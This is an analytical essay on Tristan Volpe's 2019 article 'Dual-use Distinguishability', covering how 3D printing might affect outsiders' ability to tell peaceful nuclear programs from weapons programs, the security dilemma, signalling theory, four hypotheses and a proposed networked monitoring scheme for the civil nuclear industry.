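# Tristan Volpe's "Dual-use distinguishability" (2019): 3D printing and telling peaceful from military nuclear programs

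## The problem the article addressed and how Volpe came to it

Tristan Volpe, a political scientist at the US Naval Postgraduate School, published *Dual-use Distinguishability* in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, online on 22 August 2019 and in print in volume 42, issue 6 (pages 814–840). He asks whether states will become more likely to race for arms, or to attack one another, as nuclear industries take up 3D printing. His answer depends on whether the technology makes bombs easier to build and, if it does, whether outsiders can still tell a program for electricity from one for weapons. He calls the ease of telling them apart dual-use distinguishability, where "dual use" means that a technology has both civilian and military applications.

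### The security dilemma

Volpe starts from the security dilemma, an old problem in the study of international relations that the German scholar John Herz named in 1950. States have no government above them, and a state that arms to protect itself cannot prove that it will never use the weapons for anything else. Its neighbours see the build-up, fear an attack and arm in turn, so the first state may end up less safe than when it began, even if no state wants a war.

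Volpe uses the version of the idea that the American political scientist Robert Jervis set out in a 1978 article. According to Glaser's summary in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), Jervis held that the size of the dilemma depends on two variables. The first is whether geography and the weapons of the day favour the attacker or the defender, known as the balance between offence and defence. The second is whether offence and defence differ visibly, so that a state preparing only to defend itself looks different from one preparing to attack.

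Together, the two variables give four possible worlds. When attack has the advantage and nobody can tell an attacker's preparations from a defender's, every arms purchase looks like a threat and waiting is dangerous. When defence has the advantage and is recognisable as defence, a state can fortify itself without alarming anyone. The other two worlds fall between these. If attack has the advantage but offensive and defensive postures look different, a peaceful state can at least show its intentions by not acquiring the attacker's weapons, and it gets some warning when a neighbour acquires them. If the postures look alike but defence has the advantage, states can still protect themselves without putting their neighbours in much danger.

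Critics of the scheme argue that armies can use most weapons for either offense or defense, and that leaders in the same period have disagreed about which had the advantage. The scheme is even harder to apply to Volpe's subject, because a uranium plant is neither an offensive nor a defensive weapon. He therefore had to rework Jervis's second variable before he could use it.

### Nuclear latency and the rules on nuclear trade

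A uranium plant gives a state nuclear latency, the capacity to make nuclear weapons at short notice, whatever the state intends. The main obstacle to building a bomb is getting fissile material, the uranium or plutonium at its core, and the two industrial processes that produce it also serve power stations. Enrichment raises the share of the useful isotope in natural uranium. Most power reactors need a modest level and a bomb needs a much higher one, but the same kind of plant can reach both. Reprocessing separates plutonium from spent reactor fuel, and the plutonium can go back into a reactor or into a weapon. A country that builds either kind of plant for sound commercial reasons therefore also moves closer to being able to build a bomb, and its neighbours know it. Volpe adds, drawing on the political scientist Michael Horowitz, that a state can build up latency over decades without worrying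 that nuclear weapons will become obsolete.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, is the main attempt to manage this overlap. States without nuclear weapons promise not to make them and keep the right to nuclear energy. Article II contains this promise. As Volpe points out, it forbids the manufacture of weapons without naming any particular activity or technology, so it is unclear whether a good deal of work is allowed. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses safeguards, meaning inspections and the accounting of nuclear material, to check that states keep the promise.

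Under Article III.2, exporters may supply nuclear material and specialised equipment to such states only under safeguards. The NPT Briefing Book's *Export controls* (2026) describes how the Zangger Committee, a group of exporting states, interprets that clause to keep exported goods out of weapons. A broader body, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), dates from 1975, the year after India's first nuclear test. It has 48 participating governments and keeps two lists of goods whose export its members control (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026). One list covers items made especially for nuclear use and the other covers dual-use items, as the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains in *Export Regulations Revised to Reflect Nuclear Group Changes*. The lists include technology and know-how as well as hardware, but authorities find it much easier to stop physical goods at a port than drawings sent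 by email.

### What 3D printing changes

Additive manufacturing, or 3D printing, builds an object in layers instead of cutting it from a block. Suckau (2025), in *Additive Manufacturing in the Military Technology Sector*, divides the work into three stages. First, a designer draws a three-dimensional model on a computer, and software slices it into thin layers and turns the slices into instructions. The printer then deposits or fuses the material layer by layer. Finishing comes last, and for a metal part it can mean milling, polishing and heat treatment.

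Computers have controlled lathes and milling machines for decades, but Volpe sees two ways in which 3D printing is new. First, building a part in layers allows shapes that no cutting tool can produce. Second, a computer-controlled cutting tool still needs a machinist with long experience, whereas the makers of printers want to put that experience into the digital build file, which contains both the design of a part and the commands for making it. Social scientists call such experience tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people learn by practice and find hard to write down. Once it is in a file, anyone who has the file can copy it or send it abroad.

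Nuclear firms want 3D printers because reactor parts are expensive to make in small batches, which take forges and foundries a long time to set up for. In the United States and Europe, the old suppliers have also been disappearing. Volpe names GE Hitachi, Russia's Rosatom and the China National Nuclear Corporation among the companies that adopted the technology for civil purposes. The American weapons laboratories were investing in it too.

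Volpe collects three worries about 3D printing from the reports of non-proliferation analysts. A state might need fewer experts if the print file contains their expertise. Rapid prototyping might shorten the years of trial and error that a weapons program normally takes. Detection and export control might weaken, partly because a room of printers gives an inspector fewer clues than a factory full of moulds and special tools, and partly because files don't go through customs.

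### The warning of 2015 and Amy Nelson's reply

Volpe had given that warning himself, in stronger terms. In 2015 he was a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, where he studied how states use nuclear technology as a bargaining chip (Carnegie Endowment, *3-D Printing the Bomb?*, 2015). He and Matthew Kroenig of Georgetown University published *3-D Printing the Bomb?* (2015) in *The Washington Quarterly*. They compared building a bomb to a giant jigsaw puzzle in which one of the hardest tasks is getting the pieces, because a state that tries to buy or build them attracts attention. With a printer and the right files, they wrote, it could make many of the pieces at home, cheaply and with little skill, "before anyone notices". They conceded that the danger had not yet fully materialised, but wrote that widespread adoption of 3D printing "will" make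 nuclear weapons easier to acquire. They feared a cascade of new nuclear states unless the United States led an international response.

At the article's launch on 1 December 2015, Volpe narrowed its claim. Tabirian and Bradley (2015), in *3-D-Printing Nuke Safeguards Pondered*, report that he said printers could not yet produce plutonium or highly enriched uranium and would not change the principles of the nuclear fuel cycle. He expected printers to help with the smaller parts, which usually take a country several years. Conceding that printers could not yet make fissile material limits the claim a great deal, because that material is the main obstacle.

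The two men wanted expert working groups and heads of government to act together to set up new multilateral frameworks, update the existing control regimes and develop technical fixes. Marco Fey of the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt gives the details in the Stanley Center's *3-D Printing Capabilities Increase*. A build file could corrupt itself after a single use. Every metal printer could carry a unique identifier and leave a matching mark on whatever it prints, so that someone, perhaps the IAEA, could trace the machines. Export rules could specify the technical parameters of the printers they cover. At the launch Kroenig also suggested splitting sensitive files across several databases and proposed an international meeting modeled on the one Henry Kissinger convened as US secretary of state in 1975.

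Fey doubted that export lists could keep up, since many countries outside the NSG already had their own printer industries. Even so, the European Union's 2025 dual-use list includes printing systems for metals, according to the European Studies Unit's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*.

Amy Nelson, a former US State Department analyst who was then a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, replied within two weeks of the launch in *The Truth About 3-D Printing and Nuclear Proliferation* (2015). She agreed that additive manufacturing was changing proliferation and called it a "game changer". She thought Volpe and Kroenig had done nuclear specialists a service by pointing this out, and she allowed that printers and easily copied design files might eventually affect nuclear proliferation.

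She disputed the urgency and the focus on nuclear weapons. She argued that conventional weapons were the present danger. Hobbyists were already printing working guns at home, and people had downloaded one Texas group's handgun files more than 100,000 times before the group took them down at the State Department's request. A nuclear proliferator faced far more obstacles. The NSG already controlled the special steel required for centrifuge parts, in both powder and solid form, so a state with a printer would still have to get the material past export officials. Printed parts also needed extensive, skilled finishing, and the methods were still in development.

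Nelson argued more broadly that the problem was digitisation, which makes information about weapons of every kind, including malware, harder to control. She therefore saw no need for new multilateral frameworks. She wanted specific controls based on technical detail, starting with printers that fuse powdered metal. She also wanted officials to discuss all kinds of weapons together, because she feared that a campaign focused on nuclear weapons would confine money and effort to that area.

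Her point about finishing has held up. Ten years later, Suckau still lists laborious finishing among the obstacles to industrial use, along with a narrow choice of materials and quality tests that often destroy the part. Suckau also reports that none of the worst-case scenarios, such as printed weapons of mass destruction, has come true. But Nelson's argument about digitisation is hard to reconcile with her reassurance about existing controls. If the rules on files can be evaded, the controls that still work are mainly those on materials and machines. The two sides also disagreed less about remedies than it seemed, because both wanted better export lists.

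### From the warning to a theory

By 2018 Volpe's own emphasis was shifting. In an analysis published that year by the Carnegie Endowment, he and Wyatt Hoffman warned that 3D printing could blur the "already fuzzy distinction" between permitted and prohibited work at civil nuclear programs. They also hoped that networked printers, an "Internet of Nuclear Things", might help suppliers keep watch. Blurring this distinction is a different problem from making a bomb easier to build, because it can harm a state that doesn't want a weapon by taking away a way to prove it.

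In April of that year Volpe co-chaired a workshop in Berlin with Grant Christopher and Ulrich Kühn, where engineers, officials and people from industry assessed the state of the field. The organisers' brief, the Stanley Foundation's *Additive Manufacturing and Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2018), is much less alarming than the 2015 article. According to the brief, current risks "appear low", and printing will change the skills manufacturers need but not eliminate the need for skill. One participant remarked that a new metal part can take years of research and development. For most of the components researchers had studied, printers could not yet compete with ordinary methods on cost, speed, safety or performance.

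The organisers were also in no hurry to recommend new controls. The NSG can take several years to turn a proposal into national rules, and the technology may have changed by then. For the time being, they saw a large role for catch-all controls, which let a government block the export of an unlisted item if it suspects a weapons purpose. Participants did not review or approve the brief. Its assessment of risk rests partly on a shortage of public data about what nuclear programs print, but such data would also be scarce if a program were printing parts in secret.

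Volpe's 2019 article appeared in a special issue of the *Journal of Strategic Studies* on emerging technology and strategic stability, which Todd Sechser, Neil Narang and Caitlin Talmadge introduced. In that issue, stability meant both how strongly states feel driven to race for arms in peacetime and how likely they are to start a conflict in a crisis. Other contributors wrote about autonomous weapons and hypersonic glide vehicles, while Volpe wrote about 3D printing, a way of making parts that is harder to connect to war.

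In 2013 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, speculated that 3D printing might let states move towards the bomb more secretly, quickly and easily. In 2017 the US National Nuclear Security Administration wrote of "new and worrisome pathways to nuclear weapons". Other analysts expected little to change. In *Dual-use Distinguishability*, Volpe argues that history supports neither view. Gas centrifuge plants and heavy water reactors led rival states to consider force, and sometimes to use it. Automated precision machine tools, the technology most similar to 3D printers, had little observable effect on relations between states. The spread of light water reactors and remote sensing even lowered the risk of conflict, because they gave states with peaceful aims a way to demonstrate their intentions.

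Scholars offered little help in sorting these cases. Work on military strikes against nuclear programs often overlooked changes in the available technology, and formal models of bargaining and preventive war treated nuclear technology only as a means to weapons, leaving out its use for electricity. Volpe wrote that none of the forecasts about 3D printing drew on a theory of conflict or specified how a new way of making parts would lead to competition between states.

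## What dual-use distinguishability means and how it works

Volpe built the missing theory by replacing Jervis's distinction between attack and defence with one between energy and weapons. He calls a state that wants nuclear technology for power an energy aspirant, and a state that wants it for a bomb a weapons aspirant. Dual-use distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell the two apart. It ranges from separating civilian from military motives with high confidence to not being able to separate them at all. Volpe puts uranium enrichment, 3D printing and other technologies that the NPT doesn't expressly forbid in the grey area between these extremes.

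### From forts to enrichment plants

The idea of inferring a state's intentions from whether a project makes commercial sense is older than Volpe's article. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, noted that a new transport link alarms the neighbours more if it has no commercial value, because that leaves only a military reason for building it. In 1906 Britain used similar reasoning to reject a Russian protest about British activities in a district of Persia. The British said the area could matter to Russia only if the Russians meant to attack the Indian frontier or wanted Britain to think they did.

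For Jervis, though, the distinction can lie in the hardware. A state with forts, fixed guns and a small army to man them cannot threaten its neighbours much, whatever its leaders want. No enrichment plant is harmless in that way, so outsiders have to judge what its owner will do with it.

Nuclear latency cannot settle that judgment because it measures only capacity. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, compiled a dataset on latency from 1939 to 2012 and found it far more common than proliferation. *Atomic Ambiguity*, a later study that uses their count, compares the 31 states that have at some time been able to enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium with the 13 that have ever had nuclear weapons. At least 18 latent states therefore never had a bomb. Some of them may have wanted one, but a measure of capacity does not show which.

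### How latency leads to conflict, and how states avoid it

Volpe's argument starts from the premise that a state endangers itself by appearing to seek nuclear weapons. A rival may start its own weapons program, which frightens that rival's neighbours in turn, until every country in the region is less safe than if none had begun. Volpe calls this a chain of proliferation. Rivals may also consider preventive war. A state with nuclear weapons can deter threats that would have worked on it before, so its rivals expect to lose bargaining power and may prefer to fight while they still have the advantage. They have to act before the state gets the weapons, because a threat of force against a nuclear-armed state is hard to believe.

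These mechanisms don't follow from latency alone. Volpe writes that latency "sets the stage" for them, and he cites work by Nicholas Miller on how outside powers can break a chain of proliferation. Other scholars see advantages in latency that Volpe leaves aside. In *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, Matthew Fuhrmann describes it as a path to greater security, despite serious obstacles, and tries to specify when it increases a state's influence and when it causes instability. In *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (2026), he returns to his claim that countries can get some of the benefits of nuclear deterrence without building the weapons. If he is right, some governments may want latency for its own sake, and neither of Volpe's types of aspirant includes them.

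Some states have built enrichment or reprocessing plants without provoking anyone, and Volpe explains this by three kinds of assurance. A state can limit what its plants can produce and let inspectors verify the limit. It can make itself vulnerable by leaving its facilities exposed to attack or by depending on foreign suppliers who could cut it off. Volpe bases this second kind on the strategist Thomas Schelling's logic of giving a hostage, since the state risks losing the program if it breaks its word. Finally, a state can bring in third parties to guarantee its promise. Volpe wants any such commitment to be "relatively immune to future geopolitical or domestic change".

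Giving this kind of assurance can endanger a state. Evan Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argued that states can reveal their motives without risking their own security only in the narrow case where offence and defence look different and neither has the advantage. He was writing about armies and navies, including the Anglo-German naval race and Mikhail Gorbachev's arms cuts. But a government that leaves its nuclear plants exposed to a neighbour's bombers faces the same problem, because the exposure that reassures the neighbour also tempts it to attack.

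### What a new technology has to change

A new technology can disturb this arrangement by changing the material capacity to make nuclear weapons or the information others have about a program's purpose.

Volpe uses material capacity as a screening test. He asks whether the technology lets states produce fissile material, or turn it into a weapon, more easily, quickly or secretly than their existing tools do. If it doesn't, it "drops out of the analysis". In his view, many innovations fail this test because they don't live up to their promise or existing methods are good enough. Some advanced technology even sets back less developed countries, which lack the skills and institutions to absorb it.

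Once a technology adds enough military capacity to matter, distinguishability determines how severe the security dilemma becomes. Suppose two new industrial processes each cut a year from the time a state needs to build a bomb. One works only in large plants that keep records inspectors can check, and the other works in any warehouse. A country using the first process for its power industry could prove that the use was peaceful. An honest country using the second would have trouble proving anything, so its rivals would have to plan for the worst. A theory based only on capacity would miss this difference, because both processes save the same amount of time.

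### Why a signal has to be hard to copy

A government seeking nuclear weapons can announce that its program is peaceful as easily as any other government can, so rivals learn nothing from the announcement. Volpe draws on an earlier book by Jervis for the idea that evidence is useful only if it predicts how a state will behave later and the state cannot manipulate it.

He makes the argument in words, but it reduces to a standard condition from signalling theory. Let *b* be what a state gains if its rivals believe it is peaceful, and assume for simplicity that the gain is the same for everyone. Let *c*ₑ be the cost of a signal to an energy aspirant and *c*𝓌 its cost to a weapons aspirant. The signal separates them when

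*c*ₑ < *b* < *c*𝓌

When *c*ₑ is below *b* and *c*𝓌 is above it, only an energy aspirant finds the signal worth sending. If *c*𝓌 falls below *b*, weapons aspirants send it too, and it no longer distinguishes the two. If *c*ₑ rises above *b*, energy aspirants also stop sending it.

Buying reactor fuel abroad instead of enriching uranium at home is an example. For an energy aspirant, the cost may be a long contract and some loss of independence. A weapons aspirant would lose its excuse for having an enrichment plant, and its supplier could shut down the reactors if it discovered the weapons program. Technology changes these costs. If a new production method makes a convincing civilian front cheap to run, *c*𝓌 falls and existing signals stop working. If the method leaves detailed records that are hard to forge, *c*𝓌 rises.

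### The historical cases

Volpe doesn't work through his historical examples as tests of the theory, and they support it unevenly.

Volpe's example of complete indistinguishability is the period before the 1950s, when nuclear technology had no civilian uses. He argues that no state could reassure another, because any investment in the technology looked like a step towards a weapon. The example is odd, because a technology with only military uses has an obvious purpose, as does a railway with no commercial value. States had no way to invest in nuclear technology peacefully, which is a different problem from being unable to tell peaceful investment from military investment.

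The example works better if expected uses count as well. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, a 1946 study meant to help clarify the American position at the United Nations, started from a US commitment to prevent destructive uses of atomic energy and promote beneficial ones. According to the report, outlawing atomic energy and sending inspectors worldwide to enforce the ban would "provide no security". New Paradigms Forum's *Nuclear "Latency" and its Discontents* adds that the report already treated any country with a peaceful nuclear power plant as a potential proliferator. A government of the time could therefore have said its research was for future electricity, and nobody could have proved it wrong.

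Gas centrifuges, which most modern enrichment plants use, are Volpe's main example of a technology that provoked the use of force. Israel has since attacked Iran's nuclear program, and a collection of essays from the European Leadership Network (2026) includes several on the damage to the non-proliferation regime. The attacks fit Volpe's theory, since enrichment can produce material for both power stations and bombs, but they fit equally well with a simpler theory that rivals attack whatever brings an enemy closer to a bomb, largely regardless of how ambiguous it looks.

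Alexander Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, gives a very different account of the centrifuge. He follows the network of A.Q. Khan, who stole centrifuge plans from the European company Urenco for Pakistan and later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. The plans were incomplete and came without the designers' practical knowledge. Montgomery cites Scott Kemp's estimate that Pakistan took six years to complete its eventual design, compared with an average of two for simpler home-grown programs. The customers also bought the same parts, so intelligence agencies learned what to look for. American and British agencies knew by 2000 that Khan was shipping equipment to Libya, and in 2003 they tracked a cargo from the factory to the ship *BBC China* and had it intercepted. Montgomery concludes that the spread of centrifuges was, on balance, a success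 for non-proliferation.

Volpe may be too optimistic about this. He concedes that North Korea chose a better design, learned to make the parts itself and probably enlarged its arsenal as a result. But his account shows that a machine's distinguishability can change with how a country gets the parts. The same centrifuge exposed its owner when the parts came through Khan's network, but was much harder to trace when a country made them at home. Volpe's theory treats the technology as the cause, but in this case the supply route mattered at least as much.

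Under the theory, automated machine tools may have had so little visible effect because they didn't make latency easier to build, or because they did but didn't change how well outsiders could tell peaceful programs from military ones. Volpe doesn't choose between these explanations when he discusses the tools, but elsewhere he cites Kemp's argument that states could already make centrifuge parts in basic workshops, which points to the first explanation.

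The theory works better for light water reactors, the most common type of power reactor. Volpe doesn't spell out how they help energy aspirants reveal their motives, but the reasons are clear. These reactors run on enriched uranium, which most operators buy from abroad. Operators also have to shut them down to change the fuel, which is hard to hide from inspectors. A country that chooses them and doesn't build its own enrichment plant therefore accepts both monitoring and dependence on suppliers. A heavy water reactor can run on natural uranium, so foreign suppliers have less leverage over the country that operates it.

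Alexander Montgomery agrees with Volpe that remote sensing, such as satellite imagery, tends to help non-proliferation. He notes that analysts using open sources have found North Korean launch sites and new Chinese missile fields. But a state with something to hide can also learn from remote sensing which kinds of building are easy to spot, and camouflage the next one better.

### Technologies that only reveal

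Volpe's rule for which technologies count looks too narrow for these examples. A satellite changes only what outsiders can see and doesn't help anyone enrich uranium, so his rule should exclude it, yet he credits remote sensing with reducing the risk of conflict. Light water reactors are a borderline case. They give a country nuclear experience and spent fuel that contains plutonium, but Volpe values them for the reassurance they offer, and a country that picks one over a heavy water reactor has arguably made it harder for itself to build a bomb.

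The test for which technologies count is also lopsided. Greater secrecy is one of the three changes that qualify a technology, even though secrecy concerns what others know. The test therefore treats a tool that hides a weapons program as a material change but excludes one that exposes it. This omission matters more now than it did in 2019. The European Leadership Network's *The NPT can't ignore emerging technologies anymore* describes antineutrino detection and AI monitoring as promising for verification and criticizes governments for neglecting such uses. Both can affect how far rivals trust each other without making a bomb easier to build.

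Volpe can reply that he uses the condition to narrow the field to technologies "with the potential to augment the threat of proliferation". On this reading, he meant it to cover only innovations that could make the security dilemma worse, and satellites are part of the setting in which a new production technology arrives. The argument about 3D printing survives, because 3D printing is a way of making things and has to meet the condition anyway. But remote sensing can no longer serve as evidence for the theory. It would be simpler to drop the condition and let capacity and information vary independently, so that a technology could matter by changing either.

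### Motives and activities

Volpe also gives two accounts of what outsiders are trying to distinguish. His abstract and most of his definitions refer to motives, meaning what a government wants. Elsewhere he writes of permitted and prohibited activities, or of civilian and military applications, as he and Hoffman did in their 2018 analysis for the Carnegie Endowment. Outsiders can observe activities with satellites and inspectors, but they have to infer motives.

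The inference can fail in either direction. A government may do only peaceful work and still want the option of a bomb, and even perfect inspections would find nothing wrong. A government may also explore weapons without having decided to build any. Alexander Montgomery lists Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany among the countries whose weapons programs never got past exploration, apparently because they lacked a clear motive to continue. He also suggests that Libya may have wanted its program partly as something to bargain away.

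A state's motives can change even if outsiders read them correctly. Jervis stressed that leaders content with the status quo "cannot bind themselves and their successors", and that a state whose forces look peaceful today may turn aggressive later. An enrichment plant can run for decades and outlast several governments, so a new leader with different aims may inherit a working plant.

Volpe could best answer that observers infer motives from activities. He asks for evidence that predicts later behaviour, and a country provides some when it commits itself to foreign fuel and open inspections, whatever its leaders privately think. He also requires assurances to survive political change, because a later government may have different aims. If a new government wants a bomb, it has to expel the inspectors or break with its suppliers, and either step warns its rivals.

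But the warning is useful only if rivals have time to act on it, and the more latency a state has built up, the less time they have. A state a few weeks from a bomb may worry its neighbours even if they are sure it is peaceful today. The answer also makes the word "motives" nearly unnecessary, since rivals are reassured by a pattern of activity that the state would lose a lot by abandoning. When Volpe returned to the concept with Jane Vaynman in 2023, they defined it by activities.

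## What 3D printing could do: four hypotheses and a monitoring proposal

Volpe turned the theory into four hypotheses about the decade after 2019. They differ on whether 3D printing changes how states build up nuclear latency and, if it does, on how well outsiders can still judge a program's purpose. He didn't test them, because his aim was to refine a theory and there was too little public data for even a rough check. Most nuclear uses of 3D printing were still in research, and weapons programs hide what they do.

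### The four hypotheses

The null hypothesis (H0) is that 3D printing has no effect on the likelihood of competition. In this case, printers may make better or cheaper reactor parts, but producing fissile material stays as hard as before and states already have other ways to get what they need. Rivals therefore have no new reason to worry.

In the worst case (H1), 3D printing makes latency easier to acquire and leaves outsiders unable to tell an energy program from a weapons program. A government can then reassure others only by building no nuclear plants. But forgoing them is also dangerous, because a rival could use 3D printing to make weapons quickly and in secret. Volpe expects governments to hedge by secretly developing nuclear capabilities, and to try to stop rival programs at the earliest stage, by force if necessary.

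Printing could also make the two kinds of program easier to tell apart (H2), but only if weapons aspirants find it too costly or difficult to work behind a civilian front. An energy aspirant could then open its digital production records to other states and the IAEA, and expand its nuclear industry without alarming anyone. Volpe expects other states to contain weapons aspirants once their steps towards a bomb are obvious. A rival that is sure of its target may also be more willing to attack than one that fears making a mistake.

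Finally, 3D printing could make it even harder, though not impossible, to tell peaceful nuclear programs from military ones (H3). States seeking weapons could deny it more plausibly and so delay or soften the reaction, while states seeking energy would find it harder to prove their restraint. Volpe expects "mild security dilemmas" for both.

He also listed signs by which analysts could tell these outcomes apart.

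| Hypothesis | What would point to it |
|---|---|
| No effect (H0) | Printing eases a few production problems but offers weapons programs nothing new, and civil firms gain little over older methods |
| No distinction (H1) | A breakthrough in enrichment efficiency, or a large cut in the fissile material a weapon needs |
| Clear distinction (H2) | Data from networked printers lets outsiders recognise normal peaceful production |
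| Blurred distinction (H3) | Theft of build files, evasion of export controls, and military production in ordinary-looking civil plants |

### Where the predictions are weak

Because weapons programs are secret, Volpe suggests watching how much the civil industry gains from printing. This is a poor substitute for watching weapons programs directly, because a power company cares about cost and certification, while a government that wants a bomb may accept expensive, unreliable parts if it can get them without an export licence.

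Volpe's two indicators for the worst case seem to measure capacity instead of distinguishability. If enrichment became much more efficient, a state could make material for a bomb in a smaller plant or in less time, but an inspector at a declared plant could still check how far the operator had enriched the uranium. Efficiency does affect distinguishability indirectly, because neighbours would have to worry about plants that used to be too small to matter. But their problem would be a loss of warning time, which they could face even if they judged every government's motives correctly. Volpe also proposes tracking whether the estimates of intelligence agencies and the IAEA become more or less accurate, which fits the concept better. However, nobody can score an estimate until the truth about a program comes out, often years later.

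The prediction of mild dilemmas doesn't match Volpe's own theory, in which he writes that this kind of blurring tends to pull nuclear programs into an "intense" security dilemma. The hypothesis also requires rivals to be fairly relaxed about a disguised weapons program but suspicious of a peaceful energy program, although the two look much the same to them.

A simple model shows what is missing. Suppose a rival thinks there is a probability *p* that a program is military. Stopping the program costs the rival *k*, and failing to stop a real weapons program costs it *L*. The rival acts when

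*p* × *L* > *k*

If *L* is ten times *k*, the rival acts once *p* exceeds 10 percent. A friendly neighbour might start at 3 percent and do nothing, however blurred the evidence. An old enemy might start at 40 percent. Clear evidence of peaceful use could lower that to 5 percent, but blurred evidence might lower it only to 25 percent, and the enemy would still act. Blurring can therefore produce a mild dilemma between friends and an intense one between enemies. Volpe's two variables describe the technology, not how hostile the states were to begin with.

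### A build file for a plutonium sphere

Volpe uses an invented case to show how peaceful and military nuclear activity can be hard to tell apart. A civilian nuclear program has learned to print enriched uranium reactor fuel on demand. During a routine check of a company's production lines and design database, an inspector finds a build file for a plutonium sphere. The company says the file belongs to an experimental project unrelated to weapons. Volpe asks whether this would clearly violate the country's promise not to manufacture nuclear weapons, and answers only that it would at least arouse suspicion.

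The file shows that someone designed or copied the object. It looks suspicious because a maker of uranium fuel has no obvious use for a plutonium sphere, just as Jervis's transport link had no commercial value. But the file doesn't show that anyone printed the sphere, that the company has any plutonium, or who put the file there. The government may have ordered the work, an employee may have acted alone, or an intruder may have planted the file. To learn more, the inspector would need the printer's records, the plant's material accounts and a convincing description of the experiment.

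Under the NPT, a member without nuclear weapons has to place all its plutonium under safeguards, so a secret stock would be a breach whatever its shape. The status of a design is much less clear, because Article II bans the manufacture of nuclear weapons but doesn't say where manufacture begins. In 1968 William Foster, who headed the US arms control agency, told the Senate that manufacture would include producing components relevant only to a nuclear explosive. On that reading, printing the sphere could be a violation if the company had no other use for it, but lawyers could still argue over whether the design file was one. The inspector in the example also has broader powers than usual. Ordinary safeguards centre on nuclear material and the records about it, and a company might well refuse to open its whole design database.

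Volpe uses the case to show how printing makes peaceful and military nuclear programs harder to tell apart, but it also shows how printing can leave evidence. A build file records some of the knowledge about shaping such a part that a machinist would carry in his head, and an inspector can examine the file.

### The Internet of Nuclear Things

Volpe's monitoring proposal builds on this possibility. Hoffman and Volpe (2018), in *Internet of Nuclear Things*, suggested that the printers, sensors and databases of the civil nuclear industry could form a network that helps suppliers and governments confirm peaceful use.

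Companies already collect much of this data for commercial reasons. Makers of metal printers build in sensors that monitor each job, and researchers hope to certify a part while the printer is still making it. *An Internet of Nuclear Things* (Hoffman and Volpe, 2019) describes how General Electric gives each of its newest jet engines a "digital twin", a computer model that receives data from the engine in flight and helps predict when it needs maintenance. In 2016 the company sold related software to the American utility Exelon for managing its power plants. The nuclear industry was using such systems mainly to run plants, but it could extend them to keep one continuous record of each part from design file to disposal.

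Suppliers would be the first to use these records for non-proliferation. A company that sold a printer, a build file or a batch of metal powder abroad could see where it went and what the buyer did with it. The Stanley Foundation reported that participants at the 2018 Berlin workshop also discussed a GPS-based "kill switch" to deter buyers from diverting the machines. With enough records, analysts could learn what ordinary civil production looks like and notice purchases or print jobs that don't fit. The IAEA could compare a government's declarations with the same data. Volpe expects energy programs to have strong economic and security reasons to join, which would leave states seeking weapons outside and "exposed to espionage and sabotage".

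#### Who would join

Companies have reasons to take part. According to the Stanley Foundation, they want to protect their intellectual property and reputation and to avoid liability, and one workshop participant said that firms cooperate on compliance instead of competing. Small firms are a weak point because some print parts to order for customers who have no printers, and might make a controlled item without realising it.

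Hoffman and Volpe saw a larger problem in the market, where Western suppliers were going bankrupt or losing business to Russia and China. Both countries used nuclear exports to gain political influence and often overlooked their buyers' lax standards. Struggling vendors might adopt networked production to save money and leave security for later. Governments haven't pushed for new verification technology, and NPT members sidelined it again at a preparatory meeting in 2025, according to the European Leadership Network.

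Staying out would look suspicious only if most honest states had joined. In the early years, a state might stay out because its supplier doesn't take part, because it can't afford the equipment or because it has something to hide.

#### What members would have to reveal

Build files contain a manufacturer's accumulated experience, and production records show how much it makes and how well. If the same company also supplies the armed forces, the records may expose military secrets, a problem that Volpe and Vaynman later called the disclosure constraint. Monitoring can also leak information. Researchers have checked printed parts by comparing the printer's sound with a reference recording, but Hoffman and Volpe point out that attackers could use such data to steal the design. A network meant to keep sensitive files from spreading would also collect them in places that attackers would want to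 break into.

#### Whether someone could falsify the records

In 2016 a university team sabotaged the build file for a drone's propeller, and the drone crashed. Hoffman and Volpe worry most about attackers who tamper with data in this way. They discuss remedies including digital signatures, chemical tags in materials and blockchains. A blockchain is a shared ledger that doesn't depend on any single database, so nobody can quietly rewrite an old entry. Vestergaard (2019), in *Better Than a Floppy*, considered using blockchains for the IAEA's safeguards information because they can make large amounts of data secure and easy to audit.

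Safeguards also have to account for cheating by the machine's owner. A ledger can show that nobody has changed an entry since it was recorded, but not that the entry was true. An operator could falsify a sensor's readings or leave a machine off the network. Inspectors would need evidence from sources the operator doesn't control, such as their own sealed sensors, powder suppliers' sales records and unannounced visits. Volpe hopes the network could reveal more about nuclear programs than safeguards do now, but it would probably work only with stronger safeguards.

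The network also leaves a gap for files that circulate outside it. In her 2015 reply in War on the Rocks, Nelson asked what would prevent someone from posting a file for a centrifuge part on the internet. A state might also be able to build centrifuges without such a file.

### The case for no effect

Scott Kemp, an MIT nuclear engineer who once advised the US State Department, made the best-known argument that manufacturing technology no longer holds states back. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp 2014) argues that nearly all states could build the basic gas centrifuge, a 1960s design, without foreign help. According to a news report on the study, Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), Kemp counted 14 countries that acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources". He says access to technology stopped being a constraint in the 1970s and 1980s. MIT News reports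 that he also found existing non-proliferation policies would not have stopped the earlier programs. If simple workshops were good enough, a better machine tool such as a 3D printer would add little.

Researchers who looked at 3D printing itself also thought it could do only a limited amount. One wrote on the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt's blog that nobody could print the core of a nuclear weapon or a complete centrifuge, but still thought the technology deserved watching. Participants at the Berlin workshop briefly mentioned that printing might allow entirely new processes, but they could only call these "known unknowns".

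Kemp's argument is a serious problem for the monitoring proposal, because a weapons aspirant could connect its civil plants to the network, share accurate records from them and make its centrifuge parts in an ordinary workshop. Joining would be only slightly harder for it than for an energy aspirant, so membership would not distinguish the two. The network can expose a weapons program only if the program depends on networked printers.

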